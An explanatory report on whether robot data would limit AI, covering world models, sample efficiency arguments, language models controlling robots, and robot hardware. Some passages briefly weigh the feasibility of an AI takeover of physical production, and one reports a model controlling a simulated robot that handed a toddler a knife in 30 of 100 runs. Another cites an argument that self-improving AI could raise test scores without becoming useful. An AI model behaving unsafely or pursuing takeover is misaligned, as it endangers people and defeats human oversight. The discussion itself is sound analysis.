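A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given the present scene and an action. Like a physics simulator, it lets a robot try out movements inside a computer, but it learns its rules from recordings instead of having them written by hand. Those recordings can show cloth, liquids and other things that physics simulators reproduce poorly. If world models worked well enough, existing video could make up for much of the missing robot data.

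### From video to the effects of actions

Training often has two stages. For the first, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hid parts of each clip in more than a million hours of internet video and trained a model to predict them. The model predicted a compressed description of the hidden parts instead of every pixel, so it could ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

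A model trained this way learns how scenes usually change, but not how a robot's commands change them. To teach it this, Assran and colleagues used under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings from the DROID dataset. They trained a second network *P* to predict the description of the next frame, *z*ₖ₊₁, from the current frame's description *z*ₖ, the arm's position *s*ₖ and its next movement *a*ₖ, minimizing the error |*P*(*z*ₖ, *s*ₖ, *a*ₖ) − *z*ₖ₊₁|. At CAICT's rate of two useful hours a day, one robot could record 62 hours in 31 working days.

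A world model can start from a photograph, whereas a physics simulator needs the shape, weight and friction of every object. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, matching a simulator's images to reality can take experts months. But a simulator's mistakes are easier to correct, because someone can adjust its friction setting to match a measurement, and a world model has no such setting.

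### Generating demonstrations

DreamGen, a method developed at NVIDIA, uses a world model to produce training examples. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, describe four steps:

1. People steer a robot through some tasks, and developers train a video model on the recordings so that it learns how that robot looks and moves.
2. The developers give the model a photograph of a scene and a written instruction, and it generates a video of the robot carrying out the instruction.
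3. Another model compares frames of the generated video and infers the movements that would lead from one to the next. It learned to do this from the real recordings, which include the robot's movements.
4. The robot's policy trains on the generated videos and inferred movements as if they were demonstrations.

The real recordings in the first step matter a great deal. In a test with a humanoid robot and unfamiliar objects, one leading video model followed none of the instructions. After training on 100 recordings of that robot, it followed 72% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4o.

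Jang and colleagues tested the whole method on nine real tasks, including folding towels, wiping up liquid and using a hammer. They used 10 to 13 real demonstrations per task (25 for folding with the humanoid) and added 40 to 300 generated ones.

| Robot | Tasks | Success with real demonstrations only | Success with generated ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid | 4 | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm | 3 | 23% | 37% |
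| SO-100 low-cost arm | 2 | 21% | 45.5% |

A harder test required behaviours that nobody had demonstrated. The video model trained on 2,884 recordings of the humanoid picking things up and putting them down, then generated 50 videos for each of 14 other behaviours, such as ironing a shirt or opening a laptop. A policy trained on those videos scored 43.2% on the real robot, compared with 11.2% for one trained on the real recordings. Scores ranged from 10% for closing a lunchbox to 95% for watering flowers, and some tasks gave part marks for just picking up the object. In places where the robot had never been, the average across 13 tasks rose from 0% to 28.5%.

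DreamGen replaces human labour with computation. Generating 240,000 examples for a simulated test took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per example. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, as *Open-HumanWAM* also found with human video.

NVIDIA's *R²D²*, an article on its robotics research, reports that the company generated synthetic data for its humanoid model GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, whereas collecting data by hand would have taken nearly three months. That is about 60 times faster, though NVIDIA sells the processors used to generate the data. The model also trained on real recordings.

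### Planning by prediction

A robot can also use a world model to choose its next movement. In the system built by Assran and colleagues, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The program draws 800 possible movements at random, predicts the outcome of each and measures how far that outcome is from the goal picture. It then draws new candidates close to the best ones, repeats this ten times and sends the resulting movement to the robot. After each movement, the robot takes a new picture and the program repeats the search.

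In tests of this approach on real arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, the robots moved a cup to its destination in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Octo, a conventional policy trained on more than a million demonstrations and then on DROID, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box.

Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, an NVIDIA world model trained on 20 million hours of video, after further training on DROID. In the laboratory where they compared the two models, V-JEPA 2 successfully moved the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. Because Cosmos generates full video, it took four minutes to choose each movement, even when considering a tenth as many candidate movements as V-JEPA 2, which took 16 seconds. At 18 movements per attempt, choosing the movements takes 72 minutes with Cosmos and about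 five minutes with V-JEPA 2.

People made the planning easier by supplying intermediate pictures of the object in the gripper and near its destination, and by trying several camera positions until one worked. Without the intermediate pictures, the program would have had to plan further ahead, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten choices at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans.

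### Testing policies without a robot

World models could also reduce the physical testing that policies need after training. Google DeepMind adapted its video model Veo with a large collection of robot recordings, then let eight versions of a policy act inside it. Compared with over 1,600 real attempts, Veo's predictions ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. Veo also predicted which changes would most reduce a policy's performance. Unfamiliar objects reduced it more than new backgrounds or clutter did. Some unsafe behaviour that appeared in the generated videos also occurred on real robots.

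*WorldEval* (2025) found a similarly strong correlation with more than 1,000 real attempts, using a world model adapted with 1,400 robot recordings. Developers could therefore discard weak policies without running them on real robots. But they could not tell from a correct ranking whether the best policy fails once in a hundred attempts or once in a thousand, so robots that must work unsupervised would still need real trials.

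Self-driving cars are the main commercial example. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes at 24 frames a second that a user can move through, and keeps them consistent for minutes, according to the NeurIPS talk summary *Genie 3*. Waymo (2026) adapted it to produce both camera images and the laser distance readings that its cars use. Engineers can now run the driving software in simulated scenes that include a tornado or an elephant.

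Waymo presents practice in a world model as preparation for rare events, but does not report how much it has improved real driving. The company's cars had already driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, so it did not avoid collecting real data.

### World-action models

A world-action model makes prediction part of the policy. It predicts what the robot's cameras will see next, together with the movements that would produce it. In terms of probability,

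*p*(video, movements | past) = *p*(video | past) × *p*(movements | past, video).

A model can learn to predict video from ordinary footage, but it needs robot data to learn which movements go with that video. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes designs that train a separate model for each task. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes the same split for footage from head-mounted cameras. For example, Ma and colleagues trained GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 on 7,831 hours of human recordings, 346 hours from real robots and 77 hours from simulation.

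NVIDIA's DreamZero shows how far a world model can reduce the need for robot data. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on internet video and trained it further on about 500 hours of teleoperation from 22 places, including homes, restaurants and offices. They then tested the robot in a new place with unfamiliar objects. On ten tasks included in its training, it completed an average of 62.2% of each task. The best conventional policy averaged 27.4%, even though it had trained on thousands of hours of other robot data before the same 500 hours.

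On ten tasks absent from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% progress and the best conventional policy 16.3%. Average progress can be much higher than the share of attempts completed. In a similar test with another robot, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but finished only 22.5% of its attempts.

The variety of the robot data mattered as well as the amount. In a smaller experiment, 500 hours of varied recordings led to 50% progress on simple tasks, compared with 33% for 500 hours of repeated demonstrations. DreamZero also adapted to a new robot after only 30 minutes of recordings, though both robots had two arms and similar grippers.

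World-action models do not always outperform conventional policies. In a comparison described in *Physical AI*, Physical Intelligence's conventional policy π0.5 folded real towels better than two versions of a world-action model called Fast-WAM.

### How predictions go wrong

Small errors add up over a long prediction. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a 10-step prediction has about a 90% chance of being entirely correct, but a 100-step prediction has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To get all 100 steps correct 90% of the time, each step would have to be correct about 99.9% of the time.

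A world model's errors are not independent. If a cup drifts out of place in one frame, the model has to continue from a scene that may never have occurred in its training data, so its next prediction is more likely to be wrong. But some errors do no lasting harm. Genie 3 can keep a scene consistent for two minutes, or 2,880 frames, which would be practically impossible if each frame had a 1% chance of ruining the scene, although consistency is easier to achieve than physical accuracy.

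Frequent real-world observations keep the errors from building up. DreamZero replaces its predicted frames with real camera images after each burst of movement, which lasts up to 1.6 seconds. DreamGen has no such correction, because its videos show events that never took place, and any drift in them ends up in the training data. *RAP-WAM* (2026) describes another remedy, training the model to continue from its own imperfect predictions. The complete system averaged 89% success on fifteen real tasks.

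Touch is a harder problem because a video can show a gripper lifting a cup with a grip that would slip in reality. Dong and colleagues' model had a similar fault when it predicted the shape of folded paper. In DreamGen's tests with the humanoid, the best video models scored only 65 to 73 out of 100 for physical plausibility, and the AI models that scored them sometimes made mistakes.

Ye and colleagues traced most of DreamZero's failures to its video predictions, which the robot followed even when they were wrong. Work that needs accuracy of less than a centimetre, such as inserting a key, remained difficult. But replacing a video model of 5 billion parameters with one of 14 billion raised progress on simple tasks from 21% to 50%, without any additional robot data.

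A planner can also exploit a world model's errors, much as a policy can exploit a faulty simulator. It picks the movement with the best predicted result, which favours movements whose results the model overestimates. If 800 candidate movements are equally good and the model's errors follow a bell curve, the chosen movement will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. Searching through more candidates increases this overestimate.

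Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in the training data. For policies that learn inside a world model, *Physical AI* suggests keeping predictions short and correcting them with real data.

### New knowledge or old video

The main dispute is whether world models create physical knowledge or only spread what was already in their training video. Some results that look like new knowledge may have come from that video. DreamGen's humanoid learned to iron although nobody had demonstrated ironing on a robot, and Waymo simulated elephants, which its cars had never encountered, but internet video contains plenty of both. Waymo credits the rare scenes in its simulations to the large and varied collection of video on which Genie 3 was trained.

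Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* They divided a set of simulated tasks into four groups and trained a world-action model on three. It succeeded 6% of the time on the fourth. When they added video of the fourth group's tasks, without any record of the robot's movements, it succeeded 70% of the time. On a real two-armed robot, the same kind of video raised success on an unfamiliar sorting task from 2.2% to 87.8% with their best design.

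Most of what the robot needed to know about the new task therefore came from video of that task. The policy also had to use its predictions while performing the task. When the researchers used prediction only during training, the simulated success rate with the added video was 6%. The policy did about as well with the model's first rough pass at predicting the future as with a finished video.

DreamZero's 39.5% on unfamiliar tasks is hard to compare with the 6%. Ye and colleagues also added no video of those tasks, but they used a larger video model and far more varied robot data, and their score counts partial progress. When they later added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the tasks, progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The margins of error are wide enough that part of this gain could be chance.

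The evidence suggests that world models apply the physical knowledge in their recordings to new situations rather than create new knowledge. A world model can combine a familiar movement with a new object or place, which is valuable and may produce behaviour that nobody has filmed. But none of these results requires the model to have discovered a physical fact that its recordings did not reveal. For example, if no recording shows how much force will strip the thread of a particular bolt, generating more video cannot supply the answer.

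All the systems that controlled robots also needed real recordings of robots to connect images with movements.

| System | Real data used | Result on a real machine |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGen, new behaviours | 2,884 demonstrations of other behaviour | 43.2% average score |
| V-JEPA 2 | under 62 hours | moved a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65% |
| Cosmos, tested by Assran and colleagues | recordings from DROID | moved neither object |
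| DreamZero | about 500 hours | 39.5% progress on new tasks |
| Best design of Zhou and colleagues | 800 demonstrations of four other tasks, plus video of the new one | 87.8% success on one new task |
| Waymo World Model | nearly 200 million driverless miles behind the company | no measured effect published with the announcement |

The table understates the total for DreamGen because its policy started from GR00T N1, which had already been trained on other robot data. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) describes world-action models as still limited by their need for recordings that include the robot's movements. Its method trains first on video alone, but the final stage still uses these recordings.

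Even so, these amounts are tiny compared with the Chinese industry's target of ten million hours. At CAICT's rate, one robot could record DreamZero's 500 hours in 250 working days, though it would have to keep moving to new places. Even if world models can only pass on what video contains, they would cover a great deal of ordinary work, because people have filmed so much of it. The shortage would last longest for work that people rarely film, such as repairing specialised factory machinery.

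## Whether more capable AI would need less physical data

Every estimate so far assumes that robots will keep learning as they do now. If AI systems took over AI research, they might find methods that need far fewer recordings, which would make the target of ten million hours much too high. How far the target could fall depends on sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

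### How far AI systems lag behind people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. At the top of that range, a model trains on about a million times as many tokens as a person takes in.

Patel's comparison with driving is closer to robotics. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles, at an assumed 20 miles an hour, took about ten million hours, which is 500,000 times as long. But a 16-year-old also has about 93,000 waking hours of experience of the physical world, and including those hours reduces the ratio to about 100. Patel, who also includes Tesla's data, estimates the ratio at 1,000 to 10,000 or more.

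Those 93,000 hours are less than a fifth of the 500,000 hours of robot data that BrainCo counted. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person might therefore already have enough hours of data. Perhaps they are not the right kind, though, since a child chooses what to touch and feels the result.

Bigger models are more sample-efficient, but only up to a point. The usual scaling law for language models gives the prediction error as

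*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ,

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of data, and the other letters are fitted constants. An infinitely large model would remove the second term and leave the third. In a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, the second term is β/α times the third. Removing it lets the third grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the total error. With the constants that DeepMind published in 2022 (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), that factor is 1.82, and the data needed falls by 1.82 to the power 1/0.28, or about 8.5 times. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve altogether.

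Some people object that evolution gave humans the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to store that much knowledge. If he is right, people's advantage comes largely from how they learn, and a better learning method could give AI systems the same advantage.

### Forethought's case for a better learning method

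Forethought expects AI systems to find such a method during an intelligence explosion inside data centres, and to learn most jobs in the wider economy, including physical ones, only afterwards. It examines four ways a lack of data might prevent this.

The most obvious objection is that today's methods would need millions of recordings of every job. Forethought answers that more capable AI systems would have a learning method that needs only as many examples as a person does, or fewer. A method developed on computer tasks could also work on physical ones. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Similarly, human learning evolved for survival on the savannah, but people also use it for string theory. Developers could do better than evolution by testing each method on very different computer tasks and a few physical ones,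 and then improving it.

Forethought sees several ways AI might come to need less physical data, including better training from scratch, learning from examples held in a model's working memory, and generating practice material from a few real examples. It is unsure about training from scratch because much of language models' progress may have come from better data, leaving it unclear how much their sample efficiency has improved, if at all.

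A second worry is that AI progress has relied on rapidly growing datasets. Forethought points out that software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and data, and that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. But some software improvements work better in larger training runs. Forethought accepts that this dependence on scale could "very plausibly block" an explosion, though it treats the problem as a shortage of computation.

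The other two problems appear as AI systems overtake people. Human experts can no longer supply better examples than the AI can produce, and newly invented techniques lack the textbooks, code and discussion from which AI systems learned the old ones. AI systems could generate their own material, but this would take extra work. Forethought argues that the extra work would slow every stage by about the same proportion and so would not stop progress from accelerating.

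Suppose three successive advances would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If scarce physical data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the slowdown compounds, multiplying the times by 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, every advance takes 18 months. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. This is a judgement, and nobody has measured whether the slowdown stays constant.

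Companies might also refuse to share recordings of their work. Forethought expects many to accept deals under which the resulting AI works only for them. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Many employers would have to cooperate, so people would see much of this happening.

### From remote jobs to robots

Binder (2026), a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, and he thinks doing every remote job would also require real-time control. He says current AI systems are not close to this level of ability. He estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about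 every year.

His evidence is that people already do skilled work through machines. Operators have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and also to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, so even crude hardware can be useful with a competent controller.

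But those controllers were people with decades of physical experience. The examples show that existing hardware can do the work, but not whether an AI could acquire the same skill without comparable experience. An animator can spend an hour on one second of movement, while a robot has only a fraction of a second to catch a falling cup. An AI that could do literally every remote job could operate robots by definition, because teleoperation is a remote job. But under that definition, Binder's argument doesn't show how much robot data the AI would need to reach that point.

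### Learning a task in twelve seconds

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports that GEN-1.5 learned physical tasks from a single example. A person demonstrated a task for 3 to 12 seconds, usually with hand-held grippers. Developers put the recording into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot attempted the task without further training. Across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and unzipping pouches, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small adjustments to the model, using five minutes of recordings per task, the average rose to 83%. Generalist AI's GEN-1 had needed about an hour of recordings per task.

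The model had already been training for more than eight months on recordings of physical work. If these included the 500,000 hours that Generalist AI held by April, the recordings were 150 million times as long as a 12-second demonstration. The ten adjustments changed the model's internal values by less than 0.15%. The company describes this kind of learning as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

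An AI that learns each new task quickly can still need a lot of data overall. If pretraining takes *P* hours of data and each of *K* tasks needs another *t* hours, the average is *P*/*K* + *t* hours per task. With 500,000 hours of pretraining and five minutes per task, the average is about 500 hours per task for 1,000 tasks and 35 minutes per task for a million.

Once a company has paid for the pretraining, however, an AI system that obtained the model could add similar skills at very little cost. Some of these skills would not need a human demonstration. A real robot also copied tasks from examples recorded in simulation, although the model's pretraining included no simulated data. It is unclear how far this extends beyond short, simple tasks. A 59% success rate at opening jars is little evidence that the model could learn to rebuild a pump from one example.

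### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models are a more direct test of whether intelligence can replace robot data. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the positions of the robot's arms, and chose where the grippers should go. Conventional software, with no trained policy, converted those choices into joint movements.

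Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, ahead of all 40 public robot policies, the best of which succeeded in 19.3%. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9%. Astra did especially well on tasks that required understanding an instruction or working out an arrangement, and badly on tasks that required difficult movements.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best public robot policy |
|---|---|---|
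| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Aligning blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Sorting objects by a written instruction | 30% | 0.7% |
| Pouring liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Building a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Inserting tubes | 0% | 59.3% |

The comparison slightly favours Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task that the robot policies did not receive. The researchers did no robot training of their own, but OpenAI may have done some.

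AI companies may have started deliberately training later models to control robots. Playground, which tests robot policies, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above every policy built for robots in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding ability would predict, which multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground attributes this to extra training on robot control but acknowledges that its results cannot establish the cause. If Playground is right, these models are weaker evidence that an AI can do without robot data.

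*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts on real robots without demonstrations. It reliably picked things up and put them down, but failed completely at some tasks that required precise movements. In simulated tasks that combined exact positioning with turning movements, it succeeded only 11.1% of the time.

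Deciding what to do seems easier for AI models than controlling precise movements. The robotics company Galbot reports in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) that Astra reached a 92% success rate at navigating by instructions but struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) examined leading models on 12 sets of tasks and found that they could recover from failed movements, but grasping and alignment still limited their performance.

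Astra also learned less from demonstrations than GEN-1.5 did. A single example lowered Astra's overall success in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and *VICTR* (2026) found that demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5, a policy trained on robot data. Zhou and colleagues, though, saw Astra learn simple movements from examples. The ability to learn a physical skill from one demonstration may itself depend on extensive physical pretraining.

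Speed and cost are further obstacles. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra pauses for seconds between movements. The model is also far too large to run on the robot itself. According to Playground, the best language model in one real-robot test completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, taking about 30 minutes and $115 for each completed task. Playground calculates that the success rate would rise to nine in ten within a year at the pace of improvement since September, or to about a quarter at the pace of the past two years.

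Language models are still uneven at controlling a simulated humanoid robot. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised every task five times, kept its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and played a toy piano perfectly. But across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

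Being good at computer work doesn't guarantee good judgement through a robot's cameras either. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that Claude models nearly always behaved safely in written scenarios. But when the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. This weakens Binder's inference from remote work to robots, at least for present models.

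Even so, progress has been fast. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not get past the step of connecting to a four-legged robot on its own. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 completed the tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest human team.

### Knowledge that comes only from trials

Even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn from evidence that does not exist. Timothy B. Lee's 2023 Understanding AI article *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb's filament. Lee argues that inventing and building things like the light bulb takes slow trial and error in the physical world, usually with help from people who will want to know what they are helping with.

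Lee accepted that future models might learn from far fewer documents, so the shortage of training data "could prove illusory". But he expected their abilities to level off near the limits of human knowledge, just as a physics student who has mastered the subject from 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading another 180.

Ordinary manual work, though, doesn't require knowledge beyond what people already have. Mechanics know how to replace a bearing, and a robot would not need to discover anything new to do it as well as they do. Lee's argument is much stronger for inventions that nobody has made, such as the microscopic weapons in some takeover scenarios.

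In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies a similar argument to AI that improves itself in isolation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An AI improving itself in a data centre could keep raising its test scores without becoming more useful outside it. On the programming test SWE-bench, for example, human maintainers would reject almost half of the code submissions that automatic graders accept.

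Reed thinks better sample efficiency would not solve the data shortage, because for most tasks the relevant data do not exist. He doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Text about a task is often only commentary on it, and an AI that had read only chess commentary would be a poor chess player. Simulation cannot supply the missing data when the answer depends on how customers or enemies will react. He also argues that AI researchers could not judge a method for learning on the job without a varied set of real problems.

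Reed's argument fits markets and wars better than manual skill. The friction of a bolt does not depend on anyone's preferences, and a company can test a robot's grip in a private laboratory. He acknowledges that AI companies could build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he expects the expense and work to slow them down.

### How far reasoning can replace experiments

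*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an article on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that reasons better needs fewer tests and learns more from each. It might find the answer in existing observations, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its guesses is correct. Engineers already prepare space probes more carefully than software because they cannot keep launching replacements.

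Edison's filaments show when this would help. If each test could rule out half of the remaining materials, 11 tests would be enough for all 1,600, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. But that requires a theory connecting the materials. If each test reveals something about only one material, a clever experimenter can still start with the most likely ones, or test all 1,600 at once, which takes far less time but requires 1,600 sets of equipment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in an interview with Lee that a smarter designer could instead choose a structure that would work despite uncertain measurements. This would require that such a design exists and performs well enough.

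A commenter answering a LessWrong post by bturtel adds that existing data probably contain patterns that nobody has noticed, which could save many experiments.

If Anyone Builds It accepts that experiments would still limit the speed of progress. In its analogy, someone spends two hours travelling to and from a shop and one hour inside. Travelling ten times faster cuts the whole trip from three hours to 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times faster.

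### If the need fell 10, 100 or 1,000 times

The same arithmetic applies to collecting robot data. The table starts from a requirement of ten million hours and compares 1,000 teleoperated robots, at CAICT's rate of two useful hours a day, with 10,000 workers wearing cameras for seven hours a day. The last column divides the hours needed by BrainCo's 500,000 hours.

| Reduction in data needed | Hours needed | 1,000 robots | 10,000 workers | Multiple of existing data |
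|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 16.7 years | 143 working days | 20 |
| 10 times | 1 million | 20 months | 14 working days | 2 |
| 100 times | 100,000 | 2 months | 1.4 working days | 0.2 |
| 1,000 times | 10,000 | 5 working days | 1 hour | 0.02 |

If preparing the equipment and testing the finished policy took another six months, the robot route would take about 17 years with no reduction in the data needed, 26 months with a tenfold reduction, 8 months with a 100-fold and just over 6 months with a 1,000-fold. Most of the time saved comes from the first tenfold reduction. A 20-fold reduction would bring the requirement down to the amount of data that already exists, so an AI could remove most of the delay without learning from as little data as humans do.

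This assumes that the existing hours cover the right work. If every learning method still needed 50,000 hours of new trials, the 1,000 robots would take about a month to record them, and much longer if each trial depended on the result of the one before.

### What each side has yet to show

Forethought has not established that AI systems could find a way to learn physical skills as efficiently as humans do. The human brain shows that such a method is possible, but not how long it would take to find. A robot that learned varied manual work from a few thousand hours of physical experience in total would be a convincing demonstration. GEN-1.5 learns tasks quickly, but only after pretraining on a huge amount of physical data, and Astra lacks precision. Binder has not yet shown that an AI skilled at remote work would also be able to control a moving body.

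On the other side, Patel measures how inefficient current AI systems are, but leaves for a later essay whether AIs with this weakness could do the research to fix it. Lee and Reed have not shown that the physical work required for a takeover depends on undiscovered facts, or that the necessary trials would have to run one after another.

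## Robot hands, reliability and production

Even if an AI system could control any robot as well as a skilled person can, it would still need robots whose hands could do the work, and factories to build those robots in large numbers.

### The sense of touch

A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent movements it can make, usually one for each joint. A gripper with two parallel jaws has one, because it can only open and close, while the robot hand that Zheng and colleagues trained has 22. More joints let a hand hold objects in more ways, but each joint adds a motor and gears that can break.

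The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that video of people working will never teach robots human dexterity, because it leaves out touch. He notes that before machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, people had already invented ways to record those signals and reproduce them elsewhere. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has done the same for touch, so developers don't yet know which signals to record.

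The signals from a human hand are complicated. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 pressure receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Other nerve endings detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, and muscles and tendons sense force.

He also describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, but she still lit the match. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, so the experiment doesn't show that vision alone is enough.

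Brooks sees a second problem in what robots learn. A typical policy maps sensor readings directly to movements, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He thinks robots will need to learn both the planning and the adjustment.

He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, after 2035. He has an interest in that conclusion because his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. But Hou and colleagues' finding that touch data improved fine manipulation supports his diagnosis.

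### Grippers and redesigned work

Brooks criticises the idea of a robot that can take over any manual job without changes to the job. Much industrial work needs only a far less capable robot. He notes that parallel-jaw grippers, which date from the 1960s, are still the dominant robot hand, and that no hand with jointed fingers has been strong and durable enough for industrial use. Suction cups are also common, and as they spread, shippers adopted soft packaging that the cups can grip more easily.

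Binder generalises from this kind of redesign, arguing that production requires dexterity today because people designed it for workers with hands, whereas a machine can have the tool mounted directly on its arm. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) also expect that the first large markets, such as warehouses and light manufacturing, will not need fully dexterous hands.

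Simple robot hands have already done better than Brooks expected. His essay cites a set of manual challenges, and Physical Intelligence's robots have since completed several of them with simple grippers, though not reliably.

Redesign helps much less with equipment that already exists. Designers of a new factory can place every bolt where a mounted screwdriver can reach it, but a power station built for human maintenance may have connectors that a mechanic has to find by feel. An AI system trying to keep today's infrastructure running would have to handle such connectors or rebuild the plant.

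Binder thinks a few tasks that resist automation would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. But those tasks could matter a great deal for a takeover, because the people doing them could halt production by stopping work.

### What a new hand does to old data

If better hands arrive, they may make the data that companies are collecting now less useful. A recording made with a two-jaw gripper has one number for how far the jaws are open. A hand with 22 joints needs 22 numbers, and the old recording doesn't show where the extra fingers should go. The new hand also looks different in the robot's camera images and touches objects in different places.

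*GraspGen-X* (2026) reports that existing methods for planning grasps require a new model whenever the gripper changes, which makes grasping the least transferable part of a robot system. Its solution is to train one model on many grippers so that the model can handle an unfamiliar one without retraining.

Generalist's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* (2026) describes the same approach on a larger scale. The company's training data covers about 9,000 variations of gripper and tool, including tongs, whisks and five-fingered hands. When staff swapped the robot's hand mid-task, the model recognised the new tool and found another way to finish the task.

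Generalist also measured how much the model's internal values changed when it was trained to use each new tool. The size of the change, relative to the size of the original values, ranged from 2.5% to 11.4%, and a power screwdriver required more change than tongs. GEN-1.5 learned new tasks with changes of less than 0.15%. These results come from different models and amounts of training, but they suggest that a new hand requires a bigger adjustment than a new task. The company gives no success rates for the new tools.

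When a company switches to a new robot hand, the amount of data it must replace depends on how much of the old data remains useful. Suppose it has 500,000 hours of recordings and the new hand makes a fifth of them useless. At CAICT's rate, replacing those 100,000 hours by teleoperation would take 167 robots one year. If the new hand made all of the recordings useless, it would take 833 robots. Transfer therefore lets the company collect a moderate amount of new data instead of starting over, provided that the new hand resembles those in the training data.

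### Batteries, wear and repair

Battery life limits mobile robots more than fixed ones, which can run on mains power. Binder assumes a humanoid uses 1 kilowatt, so a 2-kilowatt-hour battery would last two hours. If recharging took an hour, the robot could work 16 hours a day, or longer with spare batteries. Battery supply is unlikely to limit robot production, because a million such robots would need only 0.1% of the 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries that, according to Denain and Rivière, the world makes each year.

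Wear is a more serious limit on the size of a fleet. If factories make *P* robots a year and each lasts *L* years, the fleet stops growing at *P* × *L* robots. With 500,000 new robots a year and a life of three years, the limit is 1.5 million, and from then on every new robot replaces a broken one. Hands may wear out much sooner than the rest of the body. If they lasted six months, each robot would use six sets in three years.

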